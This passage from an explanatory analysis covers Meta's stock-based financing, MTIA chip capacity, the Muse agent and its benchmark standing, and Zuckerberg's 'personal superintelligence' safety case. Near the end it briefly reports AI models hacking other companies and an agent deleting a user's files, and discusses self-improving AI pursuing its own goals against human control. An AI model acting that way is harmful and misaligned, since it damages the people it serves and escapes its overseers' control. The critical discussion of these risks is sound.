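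Zuckerberg told the committee that he would not support a large sale of stock that reduced his voting power. After eight months and 33 meetings, they settled on a new class of nonvoting shares, Class C. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), the new class will come into existence on 19 January 2027, and every shareholder will receive one Class C share for each share they own. This distribution should create a large market for the new shares from the start, which helps keep their price close to that of the voting shares. Meta can then sell more of them to raise money. It can also use them to buy companies or recruit AI researchers, as Hoffman (2026) pointed out in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*.

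The fundraising has three parts:

- Voting Class A shares worth $25 billion, which Meta priced at $625 each in late October.
- Preferred stock worth $12.5 billion, which will later convert into ordinary shares. Meta plans to use this money for general corporate purposes.
- Class C shares worth up to $60 billion, which Meta plans to sell gradually at market prices after trading begins in early 2027.

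Meta can delay collecting the $25 billion until it needs the money for data centers or chips. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) describes a forward sale, in which two banks arranged for investors to receive 40 million shares at once, borrowing them from other shareholders if necessary. Meta has until 19 November 2027 to deliver new shares to the banks and collect about $24.9 billion.

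At the October price, the three sales together would equal about 6% of Meta's market value, so existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. The new Class A shares would reduce Zuckerberg's share of the votes only slightly, from 60.6% to about 60.2%, and the Class C shares would not affect it.

Almazora reported that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were interested in buying up to $5 billion of the Class A shares between them. Critics of such deals worry that suppliers are paying customers to buy their products, which makes demand look stronger than it is. The amount here is too small to matter much, since even the full $5 billion is less than 4% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026.

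### Will the spending pay off?

Investors have questioned the spending throughout the year. Sharma and Kyal (2026) wrote in August that they were paying more attention to spending discipline, even though Meta's results had beaten expectations. After the October stock sale, analysts at the investment bank William Blair expected investors to "continue to question the financing and potential for future capital raises".

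Zuckerberg and Li reply that AI is already improving the advertising business. Advertising revenue rose 26% in the third quarter to $63.1 billion, as Meta showed 10% more ads and the average price per ad rose 14%. On the July call, Meta reported that better models had increased ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases after seeing an ad, by 15.7%. *Meta's advertising engine keeps pace with its AI build-out* (Hsiao, 2026) concluded that advertising was still growing fast enough to pay for the expansion.

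This is good evidence that some of the spending pays off, and it applies directly to MTIA, which runs ranking and recommendation models. But Meta's figures do not separate the effect of AI from everything else that raises ad prices, and Li also credited a better economy and exchange rates for the second-quarter increase. Success in advertising also does not show that the next $140 billion will earn as much as the last. Meta is buying much of the new capacity for large language models and personal agents, and Li expects its AI businesses to begin adding revenue only in 2027.

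Chips may also lose their value faster than Meta assumes. If Meta replaced the $15 billion of equipment in the earlier example after three years instead of 5.5, it would have depreciated only $8.2 billion by then. The remaining $6.8 billion, minus whatever Meta recovered by selling the old machines, would reduce profit all at once.

Meta's chip roadmap strengthens the case for replacing racks early. A gigawatt of MTIA 500 chips has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of a gigawatt of MTIA 400 chips. If Meta is short of electricity, it could get much more output from the same power by replacing old racks, even ones that still work.

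Demand for computing so far suggests that Meta's equipment is not becoming obsolete. Zuckerberg said in July that other companies were offering to buy computing capacity from Meta "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". But those offers came during a shortage and probably concerned GPUs, which many customers know how to use. MTIA chips would be much harder to rent out or resell, because their software is made for Meta.

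### What if Meta builds too much?

Melissa Otto of S&P Global, cited by Gerut, forecasts that technology companies will spend about $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. If demand for AI grows more slowly than this spending, many of these companies will have spare capacity at the same time.

According to Longport, Meta's managers told investors in October 2025 that the worst case was building capacity a few years too early, because the company would eventually grow into it. Li added in July that, for 2028 and beyond, Meta is preparing buildings and networks first and will decide later how many servers to install. She also said that Meta could sell computing power directly.

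The plan for 2028 is sensible because servers are the most expensive part of a data center and lose value fastest. Meta can leave a building half empty for several years until demand catches up, but chips would lose too much value in that time. The argument that Meta can grow into spare capacity is therefore much weaker for equipment it has already bought, and weakest for the first gigawatt of MTIA chips, which it plans to install by about September 2027.

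Meta would also probably get less for its spare capacity when it most needed to sell it. If Meta has too many chips because demand for AI is weak, its competitors will probably have too many as well, and the premium Zuckerberg described would disappear. Meta's advantage is that it could move more of its own advertising and recommendation work onto spare chips. It could also stop renting computing power from other companies as those contracts expire.

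Meta's commitments limit how quickly it could slow its spending, because it would still owe money under contracts it cannot cancel and rent on buildings it had promised to use. It has more freedom over later generations of MTIA, since the April announcement gave no amount or date for anything after the first gigawatt. Shareholders who want Meta to cut spending have little power to force it, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. They can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Meta to raise money.

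### Meta's share price and its funding

Selling stock makes Meta's funding depend on its share price, which can change quickly. After Meta published its results on 21 October, its shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading, Gerut reported. A day later, a BNN Bloomberg headline read, "Steep bill for AI buildout punishes Meta, other tech favourites".

The forward agreements should protect most of the $24.9 billion if the shares fall before Meta collects it, because Meta set the price in October. The $60 billion of Class C shares has no such protection. Because every shareholder will receive a second share for each one they own, a price of $625 before the distribution would become about $312.50 per share afterward. At that price, Meta would have to sell 192 million shares to raise $60 billion. If the price were 20% lower, it would have to sell 240 million.

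A slump in AI shares would probably not stop the first gigawatt, which Meta could pay for with cash it already has. The later gigawatts are more at risk, because Meta may have to fund them by selling shares at low prices or borrowing from more cautious lenders. If other companies cut their orders too, memory and factory capacity would be easier to get, and each gigawatt could cost less.

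## What has the gigawatt to do with "personal superintelligence"?

Meta presents the Broadcom deal as a step toward "personal superintelligence", a very capable AI for each individual. Its first product under that label is Muse, an agent that does online tasks for its user. Meta has not said that any MTIA chip runs Muse today, although most of the chips expected in the first gigawatt would be suited to running it. One gigawatt should be ample for Muse's present users, but far too little for an agent that ran continuously for everyone who uses Meta's apps.

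### What Zuckerberg means by the phrase

Zuckerberg set out the idea in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025. He wrote that everyone would have an AI that helps them reach their goals, create things, be a better friend and become the person they want to be. The AI would know its user "deeply", and people would use it mainly through devices such as glasses, which can see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears.

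He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who want to direct superintelligence "centrally towards automating all valuable work" and have humanity live on "a dole of its output". Under central automation, a few institutions would decide what the AI produces and other people would receive a share, whereas Zuckerberg wants each person to direct their own AI. The two overlap in practice, because a shop owner who tells a personal agent to do the accounts is automating a bookkeeper's work.

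Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, a definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in a 2014 book. That definition sets a level of ability, and the word "personal" adds only who directs the AI. Zuckerberg's letter specifies no level of ability and no test. Its only timetable is a remark that the rest of the decade will probably be decisive.

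Meta does not claim to have reached superintelligence in the usual sense. In an interview for Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called Muse an early step. In October, Zuckerberg told investors he expected to reach superintelligence by continuing to scale up Meta's models, according to a Chinese translation of the earnings call in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

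### The Muse agent

Meta created a division called Superintelligence Labs in 2025 to pursue the goal. Its first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta announced the Broadcom deal six days later.

The agent followed on 8 September. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser. A second agent on the same machine, called Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as a purchase. It pays with a single-use card number, so the merchant never receives the real one.

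Muse is free for most purposes, and subscriptions for heavier use cost $20 or $100 a month. It launched in the United States and later reached Canada. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), dated 7 December, added the European Union.

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Zuckerberg said about 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million, used it on any given day. That is a fast start for a new product, but less than 0.1% of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps daily. Some weeks after the launch, internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed more than 3 million people giving Muse at least one instruction a week. The figures are roughly consistent and suggest that many people who set up an account seldom return.

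Shopping is the most common use. Eastmoney reported that over a quarter of users shop this way and that their average order exceeds $200. Such tasks are useful, but they are far from the inventions and scientific discoveries that Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to bring.

### How Meta's models compare

On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder, a more capable model for personal and professional agents, according to *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026). Zuckerberg called it Meta's first frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced available. Muse Ember, a much cheaper model, followed in November.

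The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. It published the competitors' scores in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) added scores for Meta's two models in November. All scores in the table except Gemini's and Kimi's are for the model's highest effort setting.

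| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | Not given |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |

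By this measure, Muse Wonder is well behind the leaders and expensive for what it does. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher at less than a fifth of the cost. Muse Wonder does better on some individual tests, and a version called Muse Wonder Full led all models on one test of office work.

Meta had ranked higher a few weeks earlier. On 2 September, Muse Spark 1.3 was third with 62 points, behind two Anthropic models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). The two scores are not comparable because Artificial Analysis added or revised five of the nine tests between the two rankings. Anthropic had also released a stronger model by the later one.

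Muse Ember is a better result for Meta's plan. It matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost and equaled Muse Wonder on AutomationBench-AA, another office-work test. Its main weakness is knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that it answered only 21% of factual questions correctly and declined to answer 64%. Declining is much better than guessing for an agent that can look things up in a browser.

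The index is still an incomplete measure of a personal agent's usefulness, because it doesn't track how often Muse books the right flight or whether the user is better off after letting it negotiate a bill.

### Which chips run Muse

In its April announcement, Meta called MTIA "optimized for inference and recommendation at scale" and linked the gigawatt to personal superintelligence, but did not say which chips would serve which products. The chips already in use, up to the MTIA 300, rank and recommend content, including ads. Meta wrote in the spring that it had "tested" MTIA with language models such as Llama, which does not mean that a chatbot runs on it. Meta intends the newer chips mainly for generative AI but has not announced that any are in regular service.

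Muse therefore probably runs on GPUs for now. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) credits the first phase of Meta's Ohio supercluster with making the Muse models possible, and Meta trains its largest language models on GPUs. Meta did not name any chips in its launch announcement for the agent, though it would have good reason to advertise MTIA if MTIA were already running its most successful new product.

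The link to the later chips, the MTIA 450 and 500, is more convincing. Zuckerberg told investors that training is a large fixed cost. It is the same whether a million or a billion people use the model, but each task an agent performs requires more inference. An agent for billions of people would therefore need far more inference than training, and Meta designed both chips with the memory bandwidth that generating text requires.

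However, Meta has not reserved any of the gigawatt for Muse. It also sells access to its models to other companies and offers a programming tool, Muse Code. Zuckerberg told investors it was an advantage that Meta could move computing power between businesses. If Muse grows slowly, Meta could use the chips to serve those customers or rank Instagram videos instead.

Muse also needs ordinary processors, rather than accelerators, to run its virtual machines and their browsers, and the gigawatt may not cover that hardware. Meta can fit many virtual machines on one server and presumably pause idle ones, but a billion users would still require a very large number of servers.

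### How much power each user would get

One gigawatt divided equally among the 3.6 billion daily users of Meta's apps is 0.28 watts each. Over a day that comes to 6.7 watt-hours, less than half the capacity of a typical phone battery. Even the 14 gigawatts of total computing that Meta reportedly aims for would be 3.9 watts each, and much of that will go to training, feeds and ads.

| People sharing the power | 1 GW | 14 GW |
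|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million, about the number who used Muse daily in October | 400 W | 5,600 W |
| 1 billion | 1 W | 14 W |
| 3.6 billion, all daily users of Meta's apps | 0.28 W | 3.9 W |

The middle row matters because Zuckerberg said in October that Meta was building enough computing capacity over the next few years to serve more than a billion Muse users.

A person using an agent can have much more power available than the small average, because people share the chips and few use an agent at the same moment. If everyone used Muse for 15 minutes a day, spread evenly around the clock, about 1% would be active at once, and each active user would have 27 watts.

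As a rough estimate using the earlier example of a 50-gigabyte model, one MTIA 400 could hold 238 conversations at once, so the 420,000 to 560,000 chips at a one-gigawatt site could hold 100 to 133 million. That would serve about 3% to 4% of Meta's daily users at any moment, or give every daily user 40 to 53 minutes of continuous text a day.

Those are upper limits for a fairly small model and short conversations. An agent that reads web pages and emails has to keep much more in memory. If each conversation needed 10 gigabytes instead of one, a chip could hold only 23, and the daily allowance would fall to about 4 or 5 minutes. A larger model would reduce the allowance further. Demand also peaks in the evening, though Muse could run less urgent tasks overnight.

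In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that each person's agent "will work 24/7 on your behalf". If 3.6 billion agents did so, nobody's idle time would free up power for anyone else. Even with the small model and short conversations, the agents would need 27 to 36 gigawatts of MTIA 400 chips.

Meta does not plan to divide computing equally. Zuckerberg wrote that billions of people would get free versions and that those who wanted more would pay through a "dynamic auction mechanism". An auction would allocate scarce chips to the highest bidders, who would tend to be richer users and businesses.

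### The tenfold efficiency target

Zuckerberg acknowledged in October that Muse uses a lot of computing power. He expected its efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year, and thought it could become highly profitable within several years if rapid improvement continued. He did not define efficiency, but if he meant work done per watt, a tenfold improvement would reduce the power needed for the same work from 2.8 watts to 0.28, and the agents in the 24-hour example would need about 3 to 4 gigawatts.

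New MTIA chips can provide only a small part of the gain. The MTIA 450 has 1.7 times the memory bandwidth per watt of the MTIA 400. The MTIA 500 should reach data centers only at the end of 2027, after the year in question. Most of the improvement would have to come from better software and smaller models. Zuckerberg described one such method, distillation, in which engineers train a small model on the outputs of a large one.

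Meta could reach the target by sending most tasks to Muse Ember, which cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder in Artificial Analysis' tests. Compared with sending every task to Wonder, giving Ember about 92% of tasks and Wonder only the hardest 8% would cut the average cost to a tenth. This calculation uses Meta's prices for outside customers, which may differ from its own costs, and assumes Wonder's most expensive setting, which Muse probably doesn't use. The saving also counts as an efficiency gain only if Ember does its tasks about as well as Wonder would.

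Cheaper agents may not reduce the total computing Meta needs. Zuckerberg wrote in August that people can ask only so many questions in a day, but that the number of valuable things superintelligence could invent for them is "unlimited". If he is right, users will find more for their agents to do as each task gets cheaper.

### Is it mainly marketing?

Critics called the phrase a brand from the start. Karpf (2025), who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* that the letter took "616 words to say almost nothing at all". He regards "superintelligence" as a new name for artificial general intelligence, an older goal of the industry, and thinks Meta emphasizes personalization because it has far more data on people's behavior than OpenAI or Anthropic. The technology writer M.G. Siegler also saw the word "personal" as a way for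 Zuckerberg to give himself his own talking point.

The August essay drew similar complaints. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the future in the essay as "primarily good for Meta". PPC Land, which covers digital advertising, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's chips.

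Meta's best reply is Muse's design. The agent contains no ads, and Meta says it does not share conversations or the contents of a user's virtual machine with its ad systems. Meta also promised a version by the end of 2026 that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. Outsiders could check at least some of these claims.

But Meta still has a commercial interest in what Muse does. Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects more revenue per user from Muse than from Meta's apps. Part of that revenue will come from commissions that merchants pay when Muse makes a purchase, which gives Meta a reason to favor merchants who pay higher commissions, even if another shop is cheaper for the user. Zuckerberg also told investors that people could connect Muse to Meta's other apps to personalize their content and ads, so Muse's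 separation from advertising may depend on a setting.

The criticism that there is no test for success is harder to answer. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, argues that Zuckerberg presents possible futures as imminent and changes the criteria for success when too few people adopt them, as with the metaverse, his earlier plan for shared virtual worlds. Meta now publishes figures for Muse, which is an improvement on the 2025 letter. But those figures measure how many people use the agent, and a popular shopping assistant could meet any user target without being superintelligent.

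### Would wide access make AI safer?

Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, who asked why Meta thought that it "or anyone" could control something far smarter. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. Aguirre called on governments to help pause advanced AI development.

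Zuckerberg argues in Meta's August essay that concentrated control is the greater danger. People disagree about what is good, so no single AI could serve everyone's values, and whoever controlled it would have power over everyone else. He wants many people and companies to have capable AIs that check one another. In his example, a person who had the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but trials would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

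In the comparison with lawyers, a court hears both sides before anyone suffers harm, but hackers can attack before defenders have responded. Zuckerberg expects widespread AI to make software safer overall because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws. That may be true in the long run, but until then an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

Zuckerberg's argument is weakest for biological weapons, because a million well-intentioned people cannot cancel out the harm done by one who releases a dangerous virus. He partly accepts that this risk is different. He proposes tighter control of hazardous materials and faster development of cures, and would change Meta's approach "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", but the first example could itself do great harm.

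Some critics share Zuckerberg's concern about concentrated power but don't accept his solution. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right that open-source AI is important, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems. Daly calls the choice between a controlling elite and distribution by Meta a false one, since governments could also require independent audits or make companies liable for harm.

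Muse itself gives people access to AI but not control over it, because it runs on Meta's servers and Meta can change the model, the price or the rules. Open models, which people can run on their own machines, spread control more widely. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source was necessary for a good outcome (Fortune, 2025), but a year later he said Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta has since released two open models, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, and Glimmer can run on a personal computer.

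Meta's formal safeguard, according to the August essay, is that its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is a real check on Zuckerberg's judgment, but he controls most of the votes that elect those directors.

Zuckerberg also says that Meta will align its agents with each user's goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits. He argues that if billions of people use and scrutinize such agents, Meta "will have solved alignment" with their interests. Popularity is poor evidence of that, because billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, and Meta still agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims over the safety of young users. An agent meant to serve its user can also fail. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, said an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from her computer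 after she gave it access to her email.

Computing capacity is part of Zuckerberg's safety argument. He expects AI systems to improve themselves, and thinks this could "theoretically" yield 100 times or more intelligence from each gigawatt. To keep people in charge, he wants Meta and other companies to build enough capacity that they can use some for self-improvement while individuals direct most of it. On this view, every gigawatt Meta adds for personal agents helps counterbalance AI that pursues its own goals.

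That balance could be fragile. A system 100 times as efficient, to use Zuckerberg's own figure, would need only 0.14 gigawatts to match 14 gigawatts of ordinary AI. More chips would help only if the companies serving individuals got similar improvements at about the same time. Zuckerberg considers it possible that several labs will reach self-improvement at once, but Meta cannot ensure this by buying more MTIA chips.
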